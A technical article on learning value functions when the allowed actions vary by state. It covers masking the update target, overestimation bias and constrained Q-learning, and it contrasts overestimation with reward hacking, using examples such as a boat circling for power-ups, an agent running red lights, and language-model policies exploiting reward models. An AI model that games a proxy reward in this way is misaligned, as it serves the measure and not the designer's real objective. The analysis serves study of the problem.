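# Overestimation and reward hacking in value functions learned over state-dependent action sets

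## Value functions and action sets that change with the state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Many agents use a value function, a learned prediction of how much reward an action will bring in the long run. In practice, the available actions often depend on the situation, although textbook accounts usually assume a fixed list. For example, a hospital can assign only the nurses who are on shift, and a delivery van can turn only where there is a road. The value function still commonly produces a number for every action on the list, and some of those numbers are too high. Sometimes the prediction is wrong. In other cases the prediction is accurate but the reward is a poor measure of what the designer wanted, which can lead to reward hacking.

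### States, actions and the Q-function

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

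The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following that policy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, where γ is the discount factor, because it measures how far ahead rewards still matter. It also gives an easy way to catch some overestimates. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can have a return above 100, so a network that outputs 130 for any action is overestimating.

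Let A(s) be the allowed set, the actions that the agent may take in state s. The best achievable Q-function, Q⋆, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

The expectation E is over the possible next states s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action allowed afterwards, and an optimal policy takes an action in A(s) with the highest Q⋆. Anyone who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can solve the equation by putting a guess for Q⋆ into the right side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The proof uses only the fact that the maxima of two functions over the same set differ by no more than the largest difference between the functions on that set, which holds for A(s′) as well as for a fixed set of actions.

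Textbooks mostly write the maximum over one fixed list of actions. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) describes this as a convenience in the classical theory, which can accommodate varying actions with heavier notation. The convention is less harmless on modern hardware. Graphics processors work fastest when they apply one operation to the whole table of states and actions, so practitioners keep the table rectangular and use a mask of zeros and ones to cancel the entries for actions that are unavailable in a given state.

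A(s) can be difficult to write down. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bellman–Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* that in operations research, the allowed actions are often defined by a system of capacity limits and balance equations, and there may be far too many to list. The available set can also be random. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019) makes this random set an input to the policy; the alternative is to define the state so that it already includes the set. The same paper assumes that the set is never empty. This assumption is easy to overlook, but if the set is empty, the maximum in the Bellman equation is undefined, and a designer must add a "do nothing" action or end the episode.

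### How a deep Q-network learns

Most problems have too many states for a table, so a deep Q-network (DQN) computes the Q-values with a neural network. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) applied the original design to seven video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network receives the last four frames of the game and has one output per action, so a single pass yields the Q-values of all actions. The agent stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory and trains on random samples from it, which breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive frames. For each sample, the learner computes an update target, the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, and adjusts the network to move its output for the action taken towards that target. Using the learner's own estimates in the target is called bootstrapping. A later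 version takes the next-state values from a target network, a frozen copy of the main network that the learner refreshes at fixed intervals. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, credit the target network and the memory together with a dramatic improvement in performance.

The number of valid actions in the Atari games ranged from 4 to 18, but Mnih and colleagues gave each game's network a fixed set of outputs, so the games did not test action sets that vary within a task. If A(s) changes with the state, the network needs an output for every action that is allowed in any state, and some of those outputs will be for actions outside the current A(s). Training corrects only the output for the action taken. If the agent never takes an action in the states where it is disallowed, its output in those states still changes, because it shares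 most of its weights with the other outputs, but no observed reward corrects it. The resulting value is on the same scale as the others and looks no different from them. A stored transition consisting of a state, action, reward and next state also doesn't record which actions were allowed in the next state. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (2018) therefore requires training records that include the available set.

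### Infeasible, unsafe and unsupported actions

A driver at a junction wants to get home quickly. Turning left where there is no road is an infeasible action, because nobody can carry it out in that state. The driver can run the red light, but doing so is an unsafe action because it breaks a safety limit. Both are excluded actions, outside A(s). Taking a legal side street that no driver in the records has taken is an unsupported action. It belongs to A(s), but it rarely or never appears in the training data for states like this one. "Overrated" means something different for infeasible, unsafe and unsupported actions.

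An infeasible action, such as a left turn into a wall, has no true return, so its value can't be overestimated until a convention defines that return. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) sets the Q-values of infeasible actions to minus infinity before the agent chooses, and describes masking more generally as replacing an infeasible choice with a null action. *VAM* (2026), a study of action masks in chess, gives a fixed penalty for an action outside the mask and ends the episode; as the penalty grows without limit, this rule becomes a hard exclusion. Reboul and colleagues assign zero reward and send the agent to an absorbing state, which it can never leave.

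The value assigned to infeasible actions determines whether the network's estimate is too high or too low. In a constructed example, the best allowed action is worth 8, γ is 0.9, and the network outputs 4 for an infeasible action. If infeasible actions are assigned minus infinity, any finite output is too high. If the action incurs a penalty of 10 and ends the episode, the return is −10 and the network overestimates it by 14. If the action leads to an absorbing state with zero reward, the overestimate is 4. If the agent only loses a step and receives no reward for it, the return is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the output of 4 is an underestimate. These conventions also rest on unstated assumptions about the rewards. Zero is the worst possible return in the model of Reboul and colleagues, where all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In a task where every step has a negative reward, ending immediately with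 a return of zero would be the best available outcome, and an agent would learn to choose infeasible actions.

**Unsafe actions.** Suppose the reward is −1 per minute of driving, without discounting, and the journey takes 12 minutes on average if the driver waits at a red light and 10 if the driver runs it. Q-values of −12 for waiting and −10 for running the light are then exactly right, and an agent that maximises them runs the light. The −10 is too high only by the standard of an objective that includes other people's safety, which the reward leaves out. Better estimation cannot fix this, so the designer has to change the reward, add a constraint or remove the action from A(s).

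Reboul and colleagues point out that work on constrained decision processes mostly controls expected costs, which is a weaker requirement than never taking a forbidden action. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) add in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints shift the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. For example, a constraint for "drive considerately" is harder to state than one for stopping at a red light.

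**Unsupported actions.** The side street might take 7 minutes or 15. Its return is definite, but the records do not contain it. Overrating the street here means predicting a higher return than the driver would get by trying it. An agent that is free to experiment can try the street and correct the error, but one that learns offline, from a fixed set of past records, cannot. Chen, Chi and colleagues count this kind of limited coverage among the fundamental challenges of offline learning. A more flexible network does not necessarily extrapolate better. In a small experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted one curve per action to exact values, leaving out a few states for each action. A curve flexible enough to pass through every sampled point had larger errors at the omitted states than a stiffer one.

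Impossible, forbidden and untried actions can look the same in a log of past decisions. If no driver ever turned left at a junction, there may be no road, a sign may forbid the turn, or nobody may have thought of it. The builder needs knowledge from outside the log to tell which. The agent should never consider an impossible or forbidden turn, but an untried one might be the best route home.

### Overestimation and reward hacking

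Overestimation means predicting a higher return than the one actually obtained under the same reward function. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured it by running trained DQN agents and comparing the average predicted value with the discounted return the agents then collected. In the six Atari games they present, the predictions were consistently too high, sometimes vastly so, partly because taking a maximum over noisy estimates favours overestimates. Overestimation need not do harm, since raising every Q-value in a state by the same amount leaves the ranking of the actions, and therefore the choice, unchanged. Uneven errors are dangerous because they can change the ranking, and they are likely in outputs that no data correct.

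Reward hacking concerns two reward functions. The proxy reward is the one on which the agent trains, and the true reward expresses what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall a racing game in which a boat circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. (The conference version bears the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*; the two terms mean the same.) Their formal definition compares policies. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

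J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward.

In one example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under the proxy and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, while the true values are 1 and 2. The proxy and true reward functions are a hackable pair because they rank these two outcomes in opposite orders.

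Whether a pair of rewards is hackable depends on the set of policies, and therefore on which actions are allowed. Suppose the bedroom in the example is locked. The best the robot can do without the attic is now to clean the kitchen, which has a true value of 1, the same as the attic. No reversal remains among the fixed cleaning plans, so removing an action has made the pair unhackable. But if the robot can also toss a coin and clean the attic on heads and nothing on tails, that plan scores 0.5 under both rewards. It is better than cleaning the kitchen under the proxy (0.5 against 0) but worse under the true reward (0.5 against 1), so the pair is hackable again. This agrees with the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues that, over all randomised policies, the only unhackable pairs are those in which the two rewards rank policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.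 A mask can prevent a particular hack, but it does not in general fix a bad reward.

Later authors have found the definition too demanding for practical use. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that the hackability of a pair of reward functions does not show whether the policy produced by training is good or bad. Laidlaw and colleagues propose starting from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy visits, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true return below that of the base policy. This threshold is more useful for someone checking a system, since a new system usually replaces an existing practice whose results are known. Both criticisms leave intact the core idea that reward hacking raises the return under the proxy reward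 while lowering it under the true objective.

Overestimation is an error in the estimate, whereas reward hacking starts from an error in the reward. A navigation system that predicts 7 minutes for a side street that takes 15 has overestimated the value of that route. An agent that runs red lights and completes its journeys in exactly the predicted 10 minutes has hacked its reward, even though its estimate is accurate. More data would correct the navigation system's estimate but would only reinforce the agent's preference for running red lights. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly distinguish offline learning, where the problem is missing coverage, from their own setting, where the reward is wrong. Both errors can occur in one system, and telling them apart requires tests that measure returns under both the proxy reward and the true reward.

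### The value function as a proxy

Still, a learned value function is also a proxy in a sense. The agent does not know the true long-run return of its actions, so it maximises the network's estimate instead. Where the two differ, maximisation favours the actions whose returns the network overestimates most. Chen, Yang and colleagues warn that greedy optimisation over an approximate value function may amplify errors in this way.

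A closely similar problem arises with language models, which developers often optimise against a reward model trained on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that the optimised policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) states that strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered. For a Q-function, the equivalent regions are unsupported actions, which its training data covers little or not at all.

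Exploiting overestimated Q-values resembles reward hacking but does not meet the definition of Skalse and colleagues, in which J₁ and J₂ are both returns under reward functions. An agent misled by its Q-values has only one reward function and a wrong prediction of the return under it, so the error is overestimation however much the agent exploits it. The distinction is hard to draw only when a decision has no later consequences, because Q(s, a) then equals the immediate reward and the same network could serve as a reward model or a value function. Exploiting the network's errors is reward hacking if the designer treats its output as the reward to be maximised, but the errors are overestimation if the designer treats the output as an estimate of a reward measured later. The designer should therefore state which function is the reward before classifying any failure.

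The remaining questions for a builder come in a natural order, since each answer depends on earlier ones:

1. Which actions belong to A(s) in each state, and is an action outside it because it is impossible or because it is unsafe?
2. Over which actions does the update target take its maximum?
3. By how much do predicted returns exceed the returns obtained, and how much of the excess comes from the maximum itself?
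4. Should the system mask excluded actions, penalise them or replace them with allowed ones?
5. If nobody can list A(s), how can the agent learn it, and how many failed or dangerous attempts will that cost?
6. If the data are fixed, which allowed actions do they leave out, and what value should the learner give those actions?
7. Which guarantees still hold once a deep network takes the place of a table?
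8. Which tests would expose overestimation, and which would expose reward hacking?

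## Restricting the update target to the allowed actions

A builder who can list the allowed actions in every state has a mask, but must still decide where in the learning program to apply it. The mask is easiest to forget when calculating the update target, because leaving it out there causes no visible fault.

### Three places for a mask

A Q-learning agent uses its list of actions in three ways. To explore, it picks an action at random. To act on what it has learned, it takes the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value in the current state. To train, it uses the highest Q-value in the next state to compute the update target.

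If exploration or the greedy choice is not masked, the agent eventually attempts an excluded action, and someone will notice the illegal move or error message. A missing mask in the update target is harder to notice, because the agent doesn't have to execute the action that attains the maximum. If that action is excluded, the program still runs normally, and the only symptom is a Q-value that is too high.

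Descriptions of masking can omit the update target. *No Prior Mask* (2023), for instance, introduces masking for value-based methods with a formula for the greedy choice, which considers only the valid actions. A programmer who implements only that formula still has to decide which actions the update target maximises over. In *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ali, Tirel and Hashim (2025) apply their minus-infinity rule to both the greedy choice and the training loss of their assembly-line scheduler, and restrict random exploration to the feasible actions.

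### A constructed example: stop or go

In a constructed example, the agent in state s can "stop", which gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, or "go", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state s′. The only allowed action at s′ is b, which gives a reward of 0.1 and returns the agent to s′. The network also has an output for an action c, which is not in A(s′). For simplicity, this untrained output stays at its starting value of 3. The discount factor is 0.9.

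Taking b forever gives a reward of 0.1 per step, so the true Q(s′, b) is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.0. The true value of "go" is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. Stopping gives a reward of 2, so the agent should stop.

If the update target takes its maximum over both outputs at s′, the target for b is 0.1 + 0.9 × max(Q(s′, b), 3). While Q(s′, b) is below 3, this equals 0.1 + 2.7 = 2.8. Q(s′, b) settles at 2.8 because that is still below 3, so the target stays the same. The target for "go" is 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Since 2.7 is more than 2, the agent goes and gets a return of 0.9 when it could have had 2.

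Masking the greedy choice does not fix this. Both actions at s are allowed, so the mask removes neither. At s′ the mask forces the agent to take b, and the agent trains on the same target of 2.8 again, no matter how much experience it gathers. The mask even removes one chance of correction, since an agent free to try c would fail, and the reward for the failed attempt would pull the output for c away from 3.

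| Where the mask applies | Q(s′, b) | Q(s, go) | Greedy choice at s | Greedy choice at s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and greedy choice | 2.8 | 2.7 | go | b |
| Update target only | 1.0 | 0.9 | stop | c |
| All three places | 1.0 | 0.9 | stop | b |

With only the update target masked, the agent learns the correct values for the allowed actions and stops at s. But the output for c is still 3, and an agent that reached s′ through a random move would attempt c. Any program that reads the Q-values, such as a monitoring tool that plots the highest value in each state, also needs the mask.

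The error in the output for c, q, does harm only when q is too high. If q is 1 or less, the maximum falls on b and all the learned values are correct. If q is above 1, the learner values "go" at 0.9q, and the agent makes the wrong choice once q exceeds 2 / 0.9, or about 2.22. If there are many excluded actions, the highest of their outputs takes the place of q, so the risk grows with their number.

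### Storing the next allowed set

The following pseudocode stores the next state's allowed set with each transition and uses it to mask the update target:

```
ACT in state s:
    A ← allowed(s)
    with probability ε:  a ← a random member of A
    otherwise:           a ← the member of A with the highest Q(s, a)
    carry out a; observe reward r and next state s′
    done ← true if the task ended at s′, otherwise false
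    if done:  A′ ← empty set
    else:     A′ ← allowed(s′)
              if A′ is empty:  A′ ← {wait}      (or: done ← true)
    store (s, a, r, s′, A′, done)

TRAIN on a random batch of stored records:
    for each (s, a, r, s′, A′, done):
        if done:  y ← r
        else:     y ← r + γ · max over a′ in A′ of Q_target(s′, a′)
        move Q(s, a) towards y
```

Q_target is the target network. Storing the sets takes little memory. At one bit per action, the masks for a million records with 18 actions take up about two megabytes.

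**End states.** No action follows an end state, so the target is the reward alone. If a time limit cuts an episode short while the task itself could continue, the return still includes later rewards. "Done" should then stay false, and the record must still include the allowed set of the last state.

A state can have no allowed action even though the task has not ended, for example when every machine in a factory is busy. Either adding a "wait" action or ending the episode solves this, but waiting lets the state's value include later rewards, while ending the episode sets it to zero. A "wait" action needs its own network output, and `allowed` must return it when the agent later acts in that state.

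Programs usually overwrite the Q-values of excluded actions and then take an ordinary maximum over the whole row. The replacement value must not exceed the best allowed value. Zero is safe in the model of Reboul and colleagues, where rewards are never negative. In a task with negative rewards, multiplying Q-values by the mask would be a serious bug, because it sets the excluded entries to 0. If the two allowed routes home are worth −12 and −15, the maximum would then be 0 instead of −12.

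Minus infinity avoids this problem but can produce invalid targets at end states. Many programs multiply the next-state term by (1 − done) to cancel it at end states. If the mask has removed every action there, the product is zero times minus infinity, which evaluates to NaN (not a number). One such target can make the loss for the whole batch NaN. The pseudocode avoids the product by testing "done" first. A finite replacement is also safe if it lies below every possible return. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that means any number below −100.

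A program can also recompute the allowed set from the stored next state during training. This works if a deterministic rule gives the set from the state alone. One advantage is that changes to the rule, such as a stricter safety limit, immediately apply to old records. If the set is partly random or depends on earlier events, the learner must store the set that actually occurred.

### Constrained Q-learning

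The stop/go example relies on a wrong output. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses a small path problem to show that the same failure can occur when every Q-value is exact. The paper compares its method, which masks both the update target and the greedy choice, with what it calls safe policy extraction, in which the agent learns ordinary Q-values and applies the mask only when it chooses an action.

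The path forks early. The lower path is safe and returns +2. The upper path forks again into a safe branch that returns +1 and a branch that passes through an unsafe state and returns +3. Ordinary Q-learning takes the unsafe branch and collects +3. With safe policy extraction, the agent still takes the upper path toward the +3, because both directions are allowed at the first fork. At the second fork, the mask blocks the unsafe branch and leaves only +1. With the mask in the update target, the value of the upper path at the first fork is +1, so the agent takes the lower path and collects +2.

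The +3 is accurate for an agent that is allowed to enter the unsafe state. It becomes an overestimate only when a mask on the greedy choice keeps the agent out of that state, because the agent then predicts 3 and obtains 1 under the same reward function. Adding a safety filter to a trained agent can therefore create overestimation in a value function that had none, since the values are still those of the unfiltered behaviour. The filter prevents the unsafe act, but the agent takes a worse route than necessary.

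Kalweit and colleagues then measured how much the masked target reduces training. They extended the path problem to trees with 1 to 10 distracting branches. The best safe path returns +2, the only other safe path returns +1, and every path that returns more than +2 passes through an unsafe state. The comparison agent used ordinary Q-learning with a reward of minus infinity for reaching an unsafe state. Constrained Q-learning needed 25% fewer samples to reach the best policy with one branch and up to 90% fewer with ten. The comparison agent has to visit unsafe states before it learns to avoid them, whereas the mask provides that information from the start. The reduction therefore reflects the benefit of knowing A(s) in advance as the number of tempting unsafe paths grows, and it would be smaller where few excluded actions look attractive.

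**Driving experiments.** The larger test concerned lane changes on a simulated motorway in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The agent had three actions: keep the lane, move left or move right. A separate controller handled acceleration and the distance to the car in front. The reward was 1 minus the relative difference between actual and desired speed, so it contained nothing about safety, traffic rules or comfort. Three constraints defined the allowed set:

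- A lane change had to be safe according to a planner that predicts the positions of nearby vehicles, and could not take the car off the road.
- The car had to move right when there was a gap of at least 10 seconds both in its own lane and in the lane to the right. It also could not move left without a reason to overtake.
- The car could make at most two lane changes in 10 seconds.

The current state alone doesn't determine whether an action will keep the agent within the limit on lane changes, because that also depends on what the agent does next. Kalweit and colleagues trained extra network outputs to predict the number of lane changes over the next five steps (10 seconds). The one-step prediction is 1 if the action is a lane change and 0 otherwise. Each longer prediction adds this value to the prediction that is one step shorter, evaluated at the next state under the best allowed action.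 Because the horizon is fixed, the sum needs no discounting, and the threshold can be set directly as two lane changes.

All methods trained for 2.5 million gradient steps on the same 500,000 transitions from a random exploratory policy. Besides safe policy extraction, the comparison included a method that subtracted penalties from the reward and one that added penalties to the training loss. The researchers tried 50 randomly drawn sets of penalty weights for each of these two methods, and every configuration was either fast with many violations or slow with few. The evaluation covered 10 training runs per method and traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles.

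The agent with the masked target was the only one that met all the constraints at every time step, and it also drove at high speed with the lowest variance between runs. Safe policy extraction did worst, and its agents stayed in their initial lane in every training run. This contrast is the most informative result for a builder, because both methods enforced the constraints when choosing actions, but only the first also enforced them in the update target. The two penalty methods also had the safety mask on their greedy choice, so they violated only the comfort and keep-right constraints.

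The researchers also trained an agent on recordings of real traffic from HighD, a data set with 147 hours of video taken above German motorways. They extracted about 20,000 transitions with about 5,000 lane changes. In simulated traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles, this agent performed as well as the one trained on simulated data, but it did worse with 50 or more. It outperformed safe policy extraction trained in the simulator. The evidence comes from one task with three actions. The finding of no violations also relies on the planner and the learned lane-change counter, so it would not reveal a poor prediction of another driver's movements.

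The greedy choice still needs a mask when the target is masked. In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020) inferred a reward function from drivers who did not follow the constraints, then trained a Q-function on that reward with a masked target. They add that the agent must also choose only among actions that satisfy the constraints. The drivers' data include excluded actions, so training changes the Q-function's outputs for those actions, but no masked target uses those outputs.

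### Allowed sets that vary at random

In the motorway problem, the agent could work out the allowed set from what it observed. In online advertising, an advert may be available on one visit and unavailable on the next because its campaign has used up its budget, even though the agent's state is the same. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* models this by drawing a new allowed set at every visit from a distribution that depends only on the current state.

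Its introductory example has two states. In the first, the agent can "stay" or "go", and either action gives a reward of 1/2. Going leads to the second state, where both actions lead back to the first. "Down" is always available there and gives a reward of 0, while "up" gives a reward of 1 but is available only with probability p. An agent that computes its Q-values as if "up" were always available will always go, expecting rewards that alternate between 1/2 and 1, but the second reward averages only p. Staying gives 1/2 every time, so going is worse whenever p is below 0.5. This threshold is the same for every positive discount factor, because the two policies' expected rewards differ only on every other step.

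With illustrative values of p = 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent that ignores availability predicts a return of (0.5 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.81) = 7.37 from the first state but obtains (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.19 = 3.58. Staying would return 5. The agent therefore predicts about twice what it gets and loses 28% of the achievable return, although it never attempts an unavailable action. Taking "up" is worthwhile when it is available, but the agent wrongly assumes that it always will be.

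The model does not need to include the allowed set in the state, because the Q-value of an available action does not depend on which other actions are available at the same moment. Once the agent has taken an action, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and that action, and the next allowed set depends only on the next state. Including the allowed set would multiply the number of states by the number of possible sets, which is over a million with 20 actions.

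A single Q-value per state and action is therefore enough, and an optimal policy needs only one ranking of the actions in each state. The agent goes down the ranking and takes the first available action. If the availability of each action is independent of the others, the expected value of a state is also easy to compute from the ranking. Let Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ be the Q-values in descending order and ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃ the probabilities that these actions are available. The expected value is then

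ρ₁Q₁ + (1 − ρ₁)ρ₂Q₂ + (1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂)ρ₃Q₃ + …

because the agent uses each action only when all the better ones are missing.

This simplification requires the allowed actions to be drawn afresh at every visit. If a closed bridge stays closed for the rest of the journey, a driver who sees it closed learns that it will be unavailable later, and a route that returns to it loses value. In that case, the state needs to include whether the bridge is closed.

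The learning rule is ordinary Q-learning with a changed maximum. After taking action a in state s and reaching s′, where the set A′ happens to be available, the learner updates

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max_{a′ ∈ A′} Q(s′, a′) ]

where α is the learning rate. The learner needs no estimate of the availability probabilities, because the sampled sets already reflect them. In the constructed example, the correct Q-values in the second state are 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 for "up" and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for "down". In one visit out of five the set contains "up" and the maximum is 5.5, and in the other four it is 4.5. Over many updates the learner averages these to 4.7, which values "go" at 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.7 = 4.73. That is less than the 5 for "stay", so the agent stays. A learner that instead took the maximum over every action it had ever seen in the second state would repeat the original mistake.

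*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* proves that a table of Q-values learned in this way converges to the optimal values with probability one, under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. Rewards must be bounded, and the learning rates for each state-action pair must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The agent therefore has to keep trying every action, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/n at the n-th update. The paper also reports using the rule successfully with deep networks on commercial-scale advertising and recommendation problems, but gives no measurements.

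Its numerical example uses a road network in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each road is open with probability 0.5 whenever the driver reaches it, except for one bridge, which is open with probability p. The driver can always wait for a fixed penalty. As the bridge becomes less reliable, the best policy spreads over more routes, and the expected travel time rises only gradually. A policy computed as if every road were open does not prepare for closures in this way.

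### Why the masked update converges

For an exact table, the earlier claim that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ has a short proof. Let T be the operation that replaces a table Q by the right side of the Bellman optimality equation:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} Q(s′, a′) ]

We assume finitely many states and actions, a fixed, non-empty A(s) for every state s, and γ below 1. The distance between two tables, ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖, is their largest absolute difference over all states s and all actions in A(s).

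Take any two functions f and g on the same non-empty finite set, and let a* be the point where f is largest. Then

max f − max g ≤ f(a*) − g(a*) ≤ max |f − g|

since g(a*) cannot exceed max g. Exchanging f and g gives the same bound in the other direction, so |max f − max g| ≤ max |f − g|. Now apply T to two tables. The rewards cancel, which leaves

|(TQ₁)(s, a) − (TQ₂)(s, a)| ≤ γ · E[ max_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} |Q₁(s′, a′) − Q₂(s′, a′)| ] ≤ γ · ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

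T is therefore a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two tables by at most γ. So Q⋆ is the only table that satisfies Q = TQ, and k rounds shrink the initial error to at most γᵏ of its size. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the error at least tenfold.

The distance between the two tables covers only allowed actions, so the excluded entries, including the 3 in the stop/go example, can hold any numbers without affecting the result. The proof also covers end states, because their next-state term is zero in both tables.

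In the stop/go example, however, the unmasked update is also a contraction if the output for c stays at 3, and it converges just as reliably, to 2.8 and 2.7. A training curve that flattens out therefore does not show whether the program masks the update target correctly.

The proof also works for random allowed sets if each state has a fixed distribution over them. The bound on the maxima holds for every set that might occur, so it also holds on average. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* states the corresponding result for state values, with the same factor γ.

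The proof does not cover allowed sets that depend on the Q-values. The limit on lane changes in the motorway experiment produces such sets, because the predicted number of changes depends on which actions the agent currently prefers. Two nearly equal Q-tables can then give different allowed sets, and the bound fails because the two maxima are taken over different sets of actions. Kalweit and colleagues give a separate convergence argument for an exact version of their method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and they leave further theoretical analysis to future work. The proof also fails for deep networks, because adjusting one output changes others. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* contains a small example in which the masked update diverges for this reason.

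### Masked targets in recent systems

A current example comes from air traffic control. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, trained an agent that steers one aircraft past others. At each step it can turn left, turn right or hold its heading, and it has three similar options for speed and for flight level, which gives 27 combined actions. Their update target is

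y = r + γ (1 − d) · max_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} min{ Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) }

where d is 1 at an end state and 0 otherwise, and Q₁ and Q₂ are two separately trained networks. Taking the lower of the two estimates counteracts overestimation. The program recomputes the allowed set from the next state and checks all the allowed actions, which is practical with only 27. Li and colleagues state the purpose of the mask in the target plainly: "to avoid bootstrapping on infeasible actions". They use the same mask when the agent selects an action and when they build the examples from which its policy learns.

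The mask is still needed with two networks, because neither receives data on an excluded action and both can overrate it. Suppose the two networks in the stop/go example output 3 and 2.5 for c. Using the lower estimate gives "go" a value of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so the agent still makes the wrong choice.

The mask in this system removes manoeuvres that the aircraft cannot fly or that fixed procedures rule out, but not those that bring it too close to another aircraft. Li and colleagues discourage these through penalties and by ending the episode. The allowed set in the code is therefore larger than the set of safe actions, although the mask is labelled "safe". In the densest traffic the system resolved 94.1% of the simulated conflicts, but the design has several new components, so this figure does not isolate the contribution of the masked target.

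Masked targets also appear in less specialised work. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of obstacle avoidance, computes its update target over valid actions only. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) combines a mask with double Q-learning, in which one network picks the best next action and the other supplies its value. The program lowers the outputs for invalid moves below those of all valid ones, and draws random moves only from the valid ones. With double Q-learning, the mask has to be applied to the network that picks the action, because masking the other network would not change the choice.

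The same program also masks every move that has failed since the last successful one, because the hidden rule does not change after a mistake and the move would fail again. Recomputing the allowed set therefore requires the list of failed moves as well as the board position, so either the stored record or the state has to include that list.

Another way to keep excluded actions out of the target is to drop the maximum. *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis* (2025) estimates the value of footballers' actions from recorded matches with SARSA, a learning rule whose update target uses the next action actually taken. A player without the ball cannot shoot, so the records contain no shots by such players, and the untrained output for that action never enters a target. The paper also masks the network's outputs to remove such actions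 from the results. In the stop/go example, SARSA would learn the correct value of 1.0 for b, because b is the only action that ever follows at s′. However, SARSA estimates returns under the recorded play. This suits an analyst who wants to rate what the players did, but an agent meant to improve on the recorded actions needs the maximum, and therefore the mask.

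## Measuring and correcting the bias of the maximum

A correct mask keeps excluded actions out of the update target, but the target can still be too high. The estimates for the allowed actions contain errors, and the maximum tends to fall on an action with a positive error. This happens even when every estimate is right on average.

In a hypothetical example, a firm can choose one of ten projects that would each earn 100, and its forecasts are off by up to 20 in either direction. The highest forecast averages about 116, but the firm earns 100 whichever project it picks. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) apply the term to Q-learning, where the overestimate enters the update target and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states.

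### The size of the bias

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the excess is. Suppose that m actions are allowed in the next state and all have the same true value. Each estimate equals that value plus an error, and the errors are independent and uniform between −e and e. The largest error is at most x only if all m errors are at most x, so

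P(largest error ≤ x) = ((x + e) / 2e)ᵐ for x between −e and e.

Let u = (x + e) / 2e, which rescales the errors to run from 0 to 1. The largest of m such numbers has density m·uᵐ⁻¹ and mean m/(m + 1). Converting back to the original scale gives

E[largest error] = 2e · m/(m + 1) − e = e(m − 1)/(m + 1).

The bias is zero with one action and e/3 with two, and it approaches e as m grows. The update target multiplies the next state's value by γ, so a single target is too high by γe(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. Thrun and Schwartz define m as the number of actions applicable in the next state, so the formula allows for action sets that vary by state.

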